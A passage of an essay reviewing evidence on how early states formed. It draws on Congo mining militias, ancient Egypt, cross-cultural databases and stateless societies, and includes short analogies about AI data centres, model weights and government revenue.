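The booms also brought violence. In 2000 the share of coltan areas that came under attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold areas. Once a group had settled, however, the people under it were sometimes better off, as Olson's theory predicts. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings and people moving in. Villages scored higher under militias (by 0.24 standard deviations) and army units (by 0.32) than with no settled group. Groups from outside the region brought no clear gain. Because armed groups may choose villages that are already doing well, he also looked at villages that groups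 left after a peace agreement in 2003. This comparison showed a larger benefit from militias (0.71) and still no clear benefit from outside groups.

Stopping armed groups from taxing people can leave those people worse off. Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, studied a military operation in Congo that stopped rebels from levying taxes. The rebels began plundering the people they had taxed, as Olson would expect of bandits who can no longer tax future harvests. Heldring describes research on a similar case in nineteenth-century Sicily, where rising demand for citrus fruit led the Mafia to offer growers protection and collect payments from them.

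Part of the difference between coltan and gold may reflect which armed groups were present during each boom. The coltan boom came during a war, when militias and foreign-backed forces dominated. By the gold boom, many fighters had joined the national army and kept their old commanders. Leaving out the army makes the coltan effect stronger and the gold effect weaker. The estimates for groups settling at gold mines are also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for coltan. The difference in how groups taxed the two minerals is better established. The histories rely on memory, sometimes of events more than a decade earlier, though the surveyors checked accounts against one another.

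These groups also had earlier governments to imitate. The NDC-R's tax tokens, for example, resembled those of the Belgian colonial state. The study is good evidence about when armed men find it worthwhile to settle and tax, but weaker evidence about how the first states arose among people who had never seen one.

### Whether Egyptians could leave

Carneiro's theory depends on how much people lose by leaving, which varies over time as well as from place to place. *Floods, droughts, and environmental circumscription in early state development* (Mayoral and Olsson, 2024) uses the variation over time to test the theory in ancient Egypt. Good Nile floods made the valley more productive, while rain in the surrounding lands made it easier to live there by herding or hunting. If Carneiro was right, the Egyptian state should have been strongest when the floods were good and the surrounding lands were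 dry.

The floods depended on summer rain in Ethiopia, while the surrounding lands depended on winter rain from the Mediterranean, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Mayoral and Olsson estimated the summer rain from a stalagmite in a cave in Oman, which gets its rain from the same monsoon as Ethiopia, and the winter rain from stalagmites in a cave near Jerusalem. Their main analysis covers 2685 to 1140 BCE in five-year steps. They scored each step as stable if one king ruled throughout, less stable if the king changed, and least stable if nobody ruled the whole country.

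Egypt was less stable when the Nile's floods were too high or too low. When more rain fell outside the valley, the state was weaker, judged by its territory and pyramid building, and instability increased after a delay. Both results agree with Carneiro, but the rain result is a more useful test because rain outside the valley should not have harmed Egyptian farmers. A failed flood could bring down a king even if nobody had anywhere to go, because it caused famine and Egyptians held the pharaoh responsible for the floods.

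Wetter surroundings may also have threatened the state by supporting more outsiders who could raid or settle in Egypt. The evidence that farmers left is thin. The rainfall record from Jerusalem has on average one reading every 28 years, so many of the five-year figures are interpolated. A change of king is also a crude sign of trouble, because kings also die of natural causes. The study therefore uses changes of dynasty as well, but these occurred in only about 3% of the time steps.

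The result for state strength changed between versions of the work. *Pharaoh's Cage* (Mayoral and Olsson, 2019), an earlier version, reported that rain outside the valley was associated with an immediate rise in military activity and pyramid building, but the published version reports a decline. The delayed instability appears in both versions, so that finding deserves more confidence. Mayoral and Olsson describe their results as associations and do not claim causation.

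In any case, they tested whether an existing state held together, not why it formed. They offer one suggestive observation about its formation, which is that the Egyptian state emerged during the driest spell of the last 8,000 years, as people from the drying land around the Nile moved into the valley.

### A problem to solve or a prize to seize

New states appeared in Mesopotamia where there was suddenly less to take, while armed groups in Congo settled where there was suddenly more. These results would contradict each other if all states had to begin in the same way, and each counts against a theory meant to explain every case. Heldring, a co-author of the Mesopotamian study, considers its result inconsistent with extractive theories. That seems fair for the river in the study but too strong as a general conclusion.

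The two places differed in ways that could explain the results. Eastern Congo had many armed men looking for income, and they could tax the ore without anyone first organizing a joint project. In Mesopotamia, the dry land had no harvest to seize until people dug a canal, and the kin groups who could dig one already had leaders and assemblies. Perhaps people create a common authority when they need something that no single group can build and moving away is hard. Armed groups may create one when visible wealth already exists and one of them can control it. Neither study can confirm this, because neither varied the shared problem separately from the visible wealth. Both conditions were also present to some degree in Congo, where villagers formed their own militias for defence. These militias made up 18% of the cases in which a group controlled a village.

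The studies also measured different things. Allen and colleagues looked for palaces, temples and territory, and found a government that coordinated but could hardly compel. Sánchez de la Sierra looked for control by force, and found groups that sometimes went on to run courts. A coercive state needs both coordination and force, and it seems either can come first. The order may affect how concentrated power is inside the state, since a lugal needed the heads of kin groups to supply labour, while a commander at a coltan mine needed his soldiers, a roadblock and miners who kept digging.

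### An analogy with data centres and model weights

The Congo study suggests only an analogy with AI. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, resemble coltan. They are large, stay in one place and use a great deal of electricity, so a government can find and tax or seize them with few officials. A copy of a model's weights (its trained parameters) is more like gold, because people can hide the file or send it abroad. A government that wanted to tax or control its use would have to monitor the people and businesses using it, perhaps through licences, payment records or inspections.

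If the analogy holds, making model weights easy to copy might not leave people freer. Because miners could hide their gold, armed groups moved into their villages and taxed them there. Widely copied models might let many people use AI, but also give governments a reason to watch more of them. Valuable data centres, by contrast, might give a government income from a few sites and less reason to build an administration that reaches everyone.

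The analogy fails in several ways. Weights are useless without computers to run them, whereas gold is valuable without coltan. Serving millions of users takes a data centre, so large-scale use of a hidden model may be easy to find. Copying a model also leaves the original in place, whereas a miner who loses gold no longer has it. An armed group could keep a captured mine running with picks and porters, but whoever seizes a data centre needs electricity, spare parts and skilled staff, and may find that the owner has locked the software.

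The biggest difference is that armed groups in eastern Congo moved into places the government did not control, while most large data centres are in countries with working tax offices and police. There, the contest is more likely to be between a government and a company, or between factions inside one of them. The Congo evidence is of little use for predicting who would win.

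## Statistical comparisons of past societies

The natural experiments in Mesopotamia, Egypt and Congo each cover a single region, and what happened there may not have happened elsewhere. Other researchers have compared dozens or hundreds of societies. They score each society on how large, centralized or autocratic it was, then look for traits that correlate with high scores.

Suppose 60 of 100 societies that grew grain had states, compared with 20 of 100 that grew root crops. Grain may have helped states form, or rulers may have made farmers plant it. Or perhaps grain grew well in river valleys, where states formed because of trade or war. The totals would be the same in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence, such as whether grain or states came first, or which crops suited the soil.

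### Crops and the surrounding land

Mayshar and colleagues argued that states need crops that officials can find and carry away. They tested this theory on the anthropologist George Murdock's collection of historical ethnic groups and on a reconstruction of how long each part of the world has had a government. Heldring reports that they found more complex political institutions in places that grew cereals. This result is unlikely to come only from rulers making farmers switch to grain, because the land favours some crops over others.

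But land can affect politics in more than one way. Heldring also describes the economist James Fenske's study of 440 African ethnic groups. Groups whose territory covered more kinds of environment had more levels of government above the local community. Herders, farmers and forest peoples have different things to sell, and Fenske argues that states formed to protect the trade between them. A state in a grain region with pasture nearby would fit either theory.

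In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) tried to establish whether grain growing or states came first. They placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages. If nearly all the cultures on one branch grow grain but only a few have states, their common ancestor probably grew grain and had no state. They used a statistical model to make many such inferences across the whole tree and estimate the order in which traits appeared.

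Grain farming most likely came before states. Societies that grew grain were more likely to adopt taxation later, and writing was more likely to emerge in societies that already raised taxes. These findings agree with Mayshar and colleagues. Intensive agriculture, however, was as likely to result from a state as to cause one, which counts against the surplus theory and fits Scott's account of rulers who extended irrigation.

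Opie and Atkinson caution that a causal reading of their results depends on the assumptions of their model, and that some of their data come from small samples. A language tree is also better at showing what people inherited than what they borrowed, because a people can copy a crop or a tax from neighbours who speak an unrelated language.

If farming did lead to states, it did so slowly. Heldring cites a comparison of modern countries in which the first state appeared on average about 3,000 years after farming. Countries that took up farming 1,000 years earlier got a state only about 300 years earlier.

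The economists Schönholzer and Francois tested Carneiro's theory in a similar way, by dividing the world into grid cells and comparing the soil in each cell with the soil around it. A cell that could yield 10 tonnes of food would count as highly circumscribed if the surrounding cells could yield 2, but not if they could yield 9. According to Heldring, circumscribed cells were more likely to have early states, whether the evidence came from individual societies, archaeological sites or the grid as a whole.

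This measure defines circumscription in advance, which avoids the problem that almost any early state can count as circumscribed. However, it doesn't show that conquest explains the correlation. Schönholzer and Francois themselves argue that people who cannot easily leave also gain more from cooperating once a state exists. The correlation is therefore good evidence that ease of leaving matters, but it doesn't show whether this is because rulers can coerce people who can't leave or because those people gain more from cooperating.

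### Whether societies keep climbing

Older theories of social evolution held that societies climb from bands to tribes, chiefdoms and states, and seldom fall back. Heldring tested this with the Seshat databank, which records more than 100 traits of 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. He studied 143 early polities (independent political communities of any size) and the 156 that succeeded them in the same places.

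He sorted them by how much the central authority controlled. At the low level, there was no central authority or there were many independent groups. At the middle level, local communities or nobles ran their own affairs under a weak central authority. The high level included confederated states and states whose rulers appointed and dismissed regional leaders. The table shows what came next.

| Starting level | Next: low, or disappeared | Next: middle | Next: high |
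|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64.5% | 9.9% | 25.5% |
| Middle | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| High | 38.3% | 11.7% | 50.0% |

Half the successions from a highly centralized polity led to a less centralized one or to none at all. Polities at the middle level were more likely to fall or disappear than to rise. If societies only climbed or stayed put, the three cells below the diagonal, which show moves down, would all be zero. Polities that rose from the low level usually went straight to the high one, which also doesn't look like a climb through stages.

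Centralization persisted to some extent. A highly centralized polity was about twice as likely as an uncentralized one to have a highly centralized successor (50% compared with 25.5%).

The first column is hard to interpret because it combines polities that became less centralized with polities that disappeared. It could include both a kingdom whose people drove out their king and one that an empire absorbed, although the second is a case of power consolidating. Heldring also left large empires out of the sample, so the table has little information about the powers that absorbed others.

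Heldring writes that middle-level polities were about six times more likely to disappear than to advance, which seems inconsistent with the table. Only 50% of their successions fall in the first column, even with disappearances included, and 30% led to the high level, so disappearing could be at most 1.7 times as likely as advancing. He may have counted successions differently for the claim and the table, but he doesn't explain the gap, and it is safer to rely on the table.

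His finding that larger communities were no more centralized is also limited in scope. He measured size by territory and excluded every polity above 400,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Paraguay, so the test can't show whether an empire of several million square kilometres needs a stronger centre.

The evidence that some peoples knew of states and declined to have one is weaker still. Heldring counted a polity as having a centralized neighbour if a centralized polity existed within 1,500 kilometres, about the distance from London to Rome, and within the same 500 years. People that far away may have known very little about their neighbour. Polities without such a neighbour included more unitary states, but Heldring says his sampling method inflates that number. At the other levels, the two groups looked much the same.

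### War and the size of states

The largest societies in Seshat expanded quickly in the third millennium BCE, stagnated in the second, expanded again in the first, and then fluctuated around the same size for about 1,500 years. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, tried to find out what triggered these expansions.

The researchers measured three outcomes. "Scale" combines the sizes of a polity's population, territory and largest settlement. "Hierarchy" is the average number of levels in the polity's army, administration and settlements. "Governance" counts eleven specialized features, such as full-time bureaucrats, judges and a legal code. The researchers then tested 17 possible causes from rival theories, in more than 100,000 combinations, to see which best predicted a polity's scores from data about it a century earlier.

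Agriculture and military technology predicted all three outcomes. The best single predictor was the spread of iron weapons and cavalry. Irrigation, trade, money, public works, social classes and grain had no consistent effect. Models that combined agriculture with public works, trade and similar functions fitted 23 to 63 points worse, on a scale where a gap of 10 leaves the weaker model with essentially no support.

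For scale, their equation is:

*next scale* = −0.24 + 1.2 × *scale* − 0.04 × *scale*² + 0.10 × *yield* + 0.00002 × *years of farming* + 0.16 × *iron and cavalry* + chance

Scale is in powers of ten, so 5 means about 100,000 people and 6 means about a million. Yield is in tonnes per hectare. The variable for iron and cavalry is 0 if a society has neither, 1 if it has one and 2 if it has both. Getting both adds 0.32 to scale, which makes a society about twice as large after a century as it would otherwise have been. An extra tonne per hectare makes it about a quarter larger. The squared term slows growth as societies get bigger, so in the model they level off until something else changes, much as the largest real societies did.

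Turchin and colleagues answer the objection that large states developed better weapons, rather than the reverse, by arguing that stateless people on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas were the first to fight on horseback. A separate Seshat study, *Rise of the war machines*, found that military technology followed world population, contact between regions, ironworking and horse riding, and that the size and government of the individual state played no major role. This makes it more likely that better weapons came before large states.

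It is less clear that war was the reason. Iron also made better farm tools, and horses carried messages and supplies as well as soldiers. Turchin and colleagues themselves suggest that the Aztecs controlled little land because they had to move troops and food on foot. If so, horses may have enlarged states partly by making distant places easier to govern. Iron and cavalry also spread so closely together that the study couldn't separate their effects.

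The researchers also couldn't measure the intensity of war directly. They tried to record 17 signs of how destructive it was, but too much information was missing, so they used the variety of weapons and armour as a substitute. In the better-documented societies, this variety was closely correlated with the signs of destructiveness. They used statistical methods to fill gaps in the other data with plausible values. They call their causal conclusions provisional and accept that an unmeasured cause could be responsible.

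The historian Walter Scheidel, who is largely sympathetic to this kind of work, objects in *Toward a New Universal History?* (Scheidel, 2026) that the Incas built a vast and varied empire without cavalry. Turchin and colleagues note that the Incas had llamas to carry loads, but Scheidel thinks this explains little and that the 2022 study "papered over" the problem. The Inca case shows that a society could become very large without cavalry, the strongest predictor, though a single exception doesn't refute a statistical tendency.

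Big Think quotes Turchin as saying that most archaeologists oppose the theory, which he attributes to their dislike of the idea that war could have good effects. Scheidel says historians mostly ignore such research, so the people who know each society best have done little to check the theory.

The result for grain may be compatible with Opie and Atkinson's, though the two seem to conflict, because the studies addressed different questions. Opie and Atkinson asked whether grain came before states. Turchin and colleagues asked whether growing grain helped to predict how large or complex a society would be a century later, once its present size or complexity was known. A region's staple crop seldom changes, so if grain helped the first state to form there, the society's earlier scores may already reflect that effect, and grain would add little to the prediction. Grain could then matter much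 less for how far a state grows than for whether one forms.

These studies also depend on how experts turn a patchy record into scores. According to Heldring's review, archaeologists have found palaces, courts and pyramids from the early states of the Peruvian Andes, yet Seshat records few signs of organized government there. This may be partly because Seshat doesn't count a ruler's palace as a government building. Such choices can carry over from one study to the next. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical work on history, covers eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat. Any agreement among those six may be partly due to their shared data.

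### Where rulers got their income

None of Turchin's three outcomes measures how many people a ruler had to satisfy. An empire's eight levels of government may consist of officials who obey one man or councils that can each refuse him. Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*. They scored 31 polities, some in more than one period, for a total of 40 observations.

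Their autocracy index runs from 0 to 6. A society scores up to four points for concentrated power, based on where decisions were made, who made them, what checks leaders faced and whether public messages glorified them, and up to two points for excluding the public from decisions and information. Each point is the average of the answers to several simple questions. Archaeologists can answer many of these from ruins, such as whether there was a walled precinct at the centre, whether the palace was more than five times as large as an ordinary house, and whether there was an open space where many people could gather.

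They then compared the index with other traits, one at a time. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the index that a straight-line relationship with the trait accounts for. An R² of 0 means that this relationship doesn't help predict a polity's score, and 1 means that it predicts the score exactly.

| Trait | R² | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Time since farming began in the region | 0.05 | 39 |
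| Population | 0.11 | 40 |
| Levels of hierarchy | 0.17 | 35 |
| Inequality in house size | 0.39 | 20 |
| Officials chosen by merit (less autocratic) | 0.53 | 31 |
| External revenue | 0.54 | 40 |
| Public ritual built around spectacle | 0.59 | 39 |

Larger polities tended to be slightly more autocratic, but population was a poor predictor of how autocratic a polity was. Teotihuacan and Monte Albán, both early cities in Mexico, shared power fairly widely, and Monte Albán did so for more than a thousand years. Mexico and Central America alone had polities at both ends of the index. Europe was no more or less autocratic on average than Asia or the Americas.

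External revenue, which is income a ruler gets without taxing the general population, by contrast accounts for more than half of the variation. Feinman and colleagues scored it on four sources: royal estates, slavery or forced labour, control of mines, and control of long-distance trade routes. A ruler who lives on taxes from farmers, craftworkers and merchants has to bargain with them and needs competent officials to collect the money, while one who owns a silver mine needs loyal people to guard it. An earlier comparison of 30 societies by the anthropologists Richard Blanton and Lane Fargher also found that external revenue was associated with autocracy.

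Causation could easily run in the opposite direction, since an autocrat is well placed to seize mines, take land and enslave people. Feinman and colleagues describe feedback between revenue, power and inequality and don't claim to have found a single direction. The Congo study gives some support to the idea that revenue comes first, since armed groups took control of coltan production and taxed it after the price rose. But the study did not measure whether the groups' commanders became more autocratic.

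Some of the correlation may also arise because the revenue and autocracy questions overlap. A polity can hardly have royal estates without a royal family, and a royal family probably has a palace and monuments, which raise the autocracy score. Living off forced labour is almost by definition a way of excluding people. The revenue score also counts only the number of sources, so a kingdom with royal estates and a mine scores 2 out of 4 whether they supply 5% of its income or 95%.

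The researchers scored societies they had studied themselves. They knew the theory linking revenue to autocracy, and they revised the questions as they went. Two of them checked the scores for consistency, but that can't remove any bias they all shared. The choice of societies also depended on which researchers took part, so Africa and South America are barely covered.

The 40 observations are also not all independent. Seven are of Rome at different times, so Roman history counts far more than that of most other places. Because each comparison used only one trait, it can't show whether external revenue would still matter among polities with similar levels of inequality or similar rituals.

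### Large states and autocratic states

The two studies suggest that larger states were not necessarily more autocratic, so military competition need not concentrate power in both senses. Turchin and colleagues found that military technology predicted a polity's size and its levels of hierarchy. Feinman, who worked on both studies, and his colleagues found that size and hierarchy only weakly predict autocracy. War may therefore explain how states became large, but not how many people their rulers had to satisfy.

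War could still affect autocracy through how rulers paid for it. The kings Tilly described needed taxes and loans, so they had to bargain with the people who supplied them. A conqueror who captured mines and slaves would gain revenue from outside his realm, and might need his own subjects less after each victory. So two rulers could win the same amount of land and end up with very different governments. Neither study tested this, because Turchin and colleagues did not measure autocracy, and Feinman and colleagues did not measure how much war each polity fought.

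Turchin and colleagues' result is also the stronger of the two, because they used the order of events, many societies and a cause that individual states probably did not control. Feinman and colleagues compared 40 observations, mostly at single points in time. The distinction between size and autocracy is reasonably well established. The claim that external revenue causes autocracy is plausible but much less certain.

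### AI as external revenue

AI could bring a government either external revenue or revenue from its own people. Suppose two governments each collect 100 units a year. The first gets 70 from a state-owned AI company that sells its services abroad and 30 from taxes on its own people. The second gets all 100 from taxes on people and businesses, many of whom earn more because they use AI. If taxpayers refused to pay, the first government would lose 30 units and the second would lose all 100. If external revenue does cause autocracy, the first country is more likely to become autocratic, even if both use AI equally.

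Taxes on a few private AI companies would be an intermediate case. The government would need to bargain with the companies, but not with most of its people. Officials and a handful of owners might then share power. The number of people who could withhold money the government needs would matter more than who owns the data centres.

The historical correlation doesn't show how large the effect would be, because it comes from societies that differed in many ways at once. It also doesn't show what happens when an established democracy with courts and elections gains a new source of income. Modern oil states are a closer guide to that. If AI also did the work that miners, guards and estate workers once did for rulers in those past societies, the correlation might understate the danger.

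Broad taxation might also protect people less than it used to. Taxpayers had leverage partly because they could hide what they had, and rulers needed many competent officials to find it. If AI let a government assess and collect taxes from millions of people with very few officials, the government could depend on their money without needing their cooperation. Its revenue would still count as internal, but the bargaining that once came with such revenue might disappear.

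## Case histories of societies without a state

Case histories can explain how people in a society without a state settled quarrels and what happened to anyone who tried to rule them. Databases such as Seshat can record that a society had no central authority, but they don't explain these details. The best-known cases vary widely. Hill peoples in Southeast Asia lived where kings could hardly reach them, and medieval Icelanders had courts but no officials to carry out the judgments. The Tiv of Nigeria turned on anyone who became too powerful, while Somalis had to manage without a state after theirs collapsed.

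### Highland Southeast Asia

In 2002 the social scientist Willem van Schendel coined the name Zomia for the highlands of Asia. James Scott used it for a smaller area, the land above about 300 metres between central Vietnam and north-eastern India, which is home to about 100 million people from ethnic minorities. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), Scott argued that these hill peoples are largely runaways and their descendants, and that over two thousand years they had fled the valley kingdoms to escape slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labour, epidemics and war.

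The kings could not easily follow people who fled. A team of oxen eats the equivalent of its cartload of grain within 250 kilometres, even on flat ground, so a cart that sets out with 1,000 kilograms of rice delivers only 200 after 200 kilometres. Courts therefore lived off nearby fields, and Scott estimated that a king could take grain and labour only within about 300 kilometres, and only in the dry season. Kings were also short of people. In 1600 Southeast Asia had a sixth of India's population density and a seventh of China's, so a village that disliked its ruler could find land elsewhere. Scott considered flight the main check on rulers.

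In the hills, people grew root crops and moved their fields often, which made their harvests hard to tax. In *Stilled to silence at 500 metres*, Scott called this "escape agriculture" and argued that hill societies were also organized for escape. Kin groups, villages and loose alliances kept what order there was, and they split and recombined so often that a king had no lasting leader to bargain with or appoint. But some highland societies had hereditary elites who controlled the land and the soldiers, as Michaud (2010) notes in *Editorial*.

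Historians have objected most to Scott's claim that people fled from Southeast Asian valleys into the hills. Lieberman (2010), in *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?*, searched Scott's notes and found very few reliable reports of such moves. Several of the largest hill minorities came from China, mostly between the 1860s and the 1890s, and other peoples were living in the hills long before they arrived. Burmese officials reported in detail on people who moved without permission, which weakens the reply that runaways leave few records.

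Borneo is harder for Scott to explain. Understanding Society's *Zomia reconsidered* (2010), a summary of the debate, explains that highlanders there also moved their fields and spoke many local languages, though no predatory lowland state surrounded them. If the same habits arose without a state to flee, they cannot by themselves be evidence of flight. People may have adopted them because they suit steep, thinly populated land.

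The historian Mandy Sadan, who studies the Kachin of northern Burma, doubts that hill life was organised around avoiding states. Scott treated Kachin villages that overthrew their chiefs as a model of resistance. Sadan (2010) replies that ranking by kinship survived in such villages, that some chiefs could read and write Burmese or Assamese and used this skill in dealing with neighbouring powers, and that the British colonial army recruited most eagerly among the groups living at the highest elevations.

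Living beyond a ruler's reach protected some hill peoples from him and also let them raid his subjects. Wouters (2012), in *Keeping the Hill Tribes at Bay*, describes how hill peoples raided the Ahom kingdom in Assam, now part of India, for grain, tools and slaves. When the king's army came after them, it usually found an empty village and burned it, and the villagers soon rebuilt. In the early seventeenth century, to stop the raids, the kingdom began letting certain hill groups collect goods and labour from villages at the foot of the hills, and it cut those villages' taxes to match. Other hill peoples conquered parts of the plains and founded their own kingdoms.

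Scott's claim about where hill peoples came from is therefore weak, but his claim that terrain made them hard to rule is much stronger. That claim still needs correcting for transport by water. Lieberman notes that Burmese kings drew large amounts of rice from Lower Burma, 700 kilometres away, and that Scott never fitted such transport into his limit of 300 kilometres. Being hard to reach protected people, and that depended on rivers and roads as well as distance.

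The hills became much easier for governments to reach in the twentieth century. Scott limited his argument to the time before 1945 because railways, all-weather roads, telephones and helicopters then let governments into the hills, where they also settled lowland farmers whom they expected to be loyal. Meanwhile, the hills had become more valuable. According to Michaud, opium, much of it from the highlands, supplied between 25% and 42% of French Indochina's colonial budget between 1898 and 1922. Maize, which came from the Americas in the sixteenth century, had helped hill peoples live on steep land, but it had also let Chinese settlers move up and join them.

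### Iceland, about 930 to 1262

Norse settlers reached Iceland in the late ninth century, and around 930 they founded a national assembly, the Althing. They had a common law and courts but no king, army or police. A few dozen chieftains made the laws and named the judges. Every farmer had to follow a chieftain but could choose which one and switch once a year. A chieftaincy was private property that a chieftain could sell, share or leave to his heirs, though it was worth little if farmers deserted him.

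The courts gave judgments, but the winner had to enforce them with help from his relatives and his chieftain. If the loser refused to comply, the court could make him an outlaw, and anyone could then kill him without owing his family compensation. A victim too weak to bring a case could transfer the claim to someone stronger, who kept some or all of the payment. The economist David Friedman argued that this gave even poor people some protection, because someone stronger could profit from pursuing their claims.

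The system lasted more than three centuries, but its rules did not stop anyone from acquiring several chieftaincies. Some historians think a church tithe introduced in the 1090s made this easier. Half of it went to the upkeep of churches and their priests. Chieftains owned many of the churches, so they gained an income that farmers had to pay whichever chieftain they followed. By the early thirteenth century, about six families held most of the chieftaincies. A farmer could still switch chieftains, but if one family owned every chieftaincy within reach, he could only switch to another member of that family.

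The leading families then fought one another for about forty years. Several of their heads became retainers of the king of Norway to gain an advantage over their rivals, and the king used them to extend his influence. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted him as their ruler and agreed to pay him taxes in return for peace and regular shipping. Norway's kings had not conquered the island, which lay about 1,000 kilometres away across open sea, but they gained control of it once a few families held power there and each wanted outside help.

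Friedman estimated that people in these final decades were killed at about the same rate per capita as in the United States in the 1970s. That suggests stateless Iceland was not especially violent even as it failed. But the count depends on sagas, which may have left out the deaths of unimportant people. Most of what historians know about the earlier period comes from texts that Icelanders wrote in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, and writers living through civil war may have made the past look more orderly than it was.

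### The Tiv of Nigeria

The Tiv, who farm the Benue valley in Nigeria, had no chiefs before the British conquered them early in the twentieth century. They numbered several hundred thousand by the middle of that century. They kept order through ties of descent. When two men quarrelled, their close relatives took sides and elders from both groups tried to settle the matter. If people from a more distant branch attacked, the two groups joined forces against them. A man might lead his relatives in one dispute without gaining any authority in the next.

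The Tiv also used accusations of witchcraft to strip men of their standing when they gained too much power. *Paths to Inclusive Political Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2016) describes this practice, drawing on the work of the anthropologist Paul Bohannan. The Tiv believed that power over others, *tsav*, was a substance that grew on a person's heart. They thought some people had it naturally but that eating human flesh made it grow, so they never fully trusted a powerful man, however much they liked him. Their word for powerful people also meant a group of witches who robbed graves to eat the corpses.

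In the summer of 1939, a wave of witchcraft accusations brought colonial government and most economic life among the Tiv to a standstill. A man named Kokwa sold charms against witches, and his followers received fly whisks that could supposedly smell out power gained through cannibalism. They pointed the whisks at the chiefs the British had appointed. Bohannan thought the movement opposed authority in general, not only the British, and the Tiv had oral histories of similar movements much earlier.

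Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that the Tiv had many would-be rulers and that social norms stopped them. Their case is persuasive but not conclusive. Bohannan worked among the Tiv from the 1940s, after decades of colonial rule, and the movement he described targeted chiefs whom outsiders had imposed, so it may have been partly a reaction to those outsiders. Evidence for the older movements is thinner because it relies on what people remembered or had heard.

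These norms also had a weakness, which Acemoglu and Robinson show by comparing the Tiv with ancient Athens. Athenian citizens could vote to exile a leader who threatened them, so they could let a state grow and still expect to control it. The Tiv believed that *tsav* lay behind every death, so they always had a reason to accuse someone. They could attack anyone who gained power, but they had no way to grant someone power and keep it limited.

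The British army did not depend on Tiv approval, so accusations could disrupt colonial rule but not end it. When Nigeria became independent in 1960, Nigerian politicians took over the state the British had built. The old Tiv norms had never been designed for holding such a state to account.

### Somalia after 1991

Somalia is different because its people had lived under a modern state and owned modern weapons. In January 1991 rebels drove out the dictator Siad Barre, and no group was strong enough to replace him. Clan militias fought over the capital, Mogadishu. War and drought caused a famine that killed more than 200,000 people.

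Elsewhere, clan elders settled disputes by customary law. If a man killed someone from another clan, a fixed group of his relatives jointly owed compensation, so relatives had a reason to restrain one another. Businesses hired guards, and some set up telephone networks and money-transfer services. Clans were evenly matched and many guns were in private hands, which kept any one militia from taking the whole country. But armed men could control a port, an airstrip or a stretch of road, and many lived by charging people to pass.

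The economist Peter Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare in Somalia from the last years of Barre's rule with the same measures from the early 2000s and found that 14 had improved. Infant mortality fell and far more people had telephones, while adult literacy and school enrolment declined. This is good evidence that life without a central government can be better than life under a very bad one, but not that Somalis did better than they would have under an ordinary government. Barre's air force had bombed one of the country's own cities in 1988, so the starting point was low. Money from relatives abroad, foreign aid and cheaper technology also account for some of the gains.

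New authorities soon appeared. In 1999 leading businessmen in Mogadishu stopped paying the warlords and instead funded militias attached to Islamic courts. An alliance of these courts took the city in 2006, and Ethiopian troops drove it out within months. Al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group that grew out of the courts' militias, then built its own courts and a tax system that collects even in areas the government holds. Since 2012 an internationally backed federal government has held the capital with the help of African troops.

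Acemoglu and Robinson describe a similar development in Colombia, where a farmer named Ramón Isaza formed a band of ten men in 1977 to fight guerrillas. By 2000 his army held about 15,000 square kilometres. One unit had tax collectors, written laws and a radio station, and built roads and a health clinic. In both countries a weak or absent government left room for armed groups that came to resemble small states, as the militias in eastern Congo did.

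In northern Somalia, by contrast, Somaliland declared independence in May 1991, and over the next few years its clan elders negotiated a peace, persuaded militias to disarm or join a common force, and gave themselves a permanent place in the government. The neighbouring region of Puntland formed its own government in 1998 but did not secede. The political scientist Nicholas Eubank argued that Somaliland's leaders shared power because they received little foreign aid and so needed taxes and loans from merchants. This fits the correlation that Feinman and colleagues found between external revenue and autocracy, but it is only one case, and Somaliland's clans also had a strong tradition of bargaining.

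### Authority for a season

Some peoples granted coercive authority for a particular purpose and then withdrew it. The police whom Plains Indians appointed for the communal hunt held power only until the hunt ended. People accepted them because one hunter who startled a bison herd could ruin the hunt for everyone. In many groups, the job rotated among warrior societies, so men who abused it might be policed by their victims the following year.

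The French sociologist Marcel Mauss described Inuit groups whose politics changed with the seasons in a different way. They spent the summer in small bands under a senior man with strong authority over his family. In winter they lived in larger settlements and shared food and property much more widely. Heldring, drawing on the work of David Graeber and David Wengrow, notes that many communities moved deliberately between larger and smaller forms of government.

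So coercive authority does not always become permanent. But the hunters who granted it temporarily had unusual advantages. They owned their horses and weapons, the task had an obvious end, and the camp scattered afterwards. The police also needed no permanent income, so there was no tax system to support them after the hunt.

### Protections and causes of collapse

| Society | What kept a ruler out | How long it lasted | What ended it |
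|---|---|---|---|
| Highland Southeast Asia | Rough terrain, moving away, crops that were hard to tax | Many centuries, though groups moved in and out of kingdoms | Roads, aircraft and settlers from the lowlands |
| Iceland | Choice of chieftain, private enforcement, open sea | About 330 years | A few families gathered the chieftaincies, then submitted to Norway |
| Tiv | Accusations against anyone who rose | Unknown | British conquest |
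| Somalia | Many guns and evenly matched clans | About two decades in the capital, less in the north | Regional governments, armed groups and foreign troops |
| Plains hunters | Rotation of the police and scattering after the hunt | Repeated yearly for generations | Conquest by the United States and the loss of the bison |

Five protections recur in these histories:

- **Exit:** people could move away or follow another leader.
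- **Illegibility:** outsiders could not easily find people or measure what they produced.
- **Dispersed weapons:** many people could fight, and no group was much stronger than the rest.
- **Norms:** people acted together against anyone who tried to rise.
- **No rich neighbour:** no outside power could both reach them cheaply and gain much by ruling them.

No society had all five protections. Iceland offered little concealment, since everyone knew where the farms were, and Somalia had no strong norm against seizing power. The protections also supported one another. Icelandic farmers could check a chieftain by leaving him, but only while there were rival chieftains to join. Once those rivals were gone, the farmers mostly used their weapons to fight in the leading families' wars.

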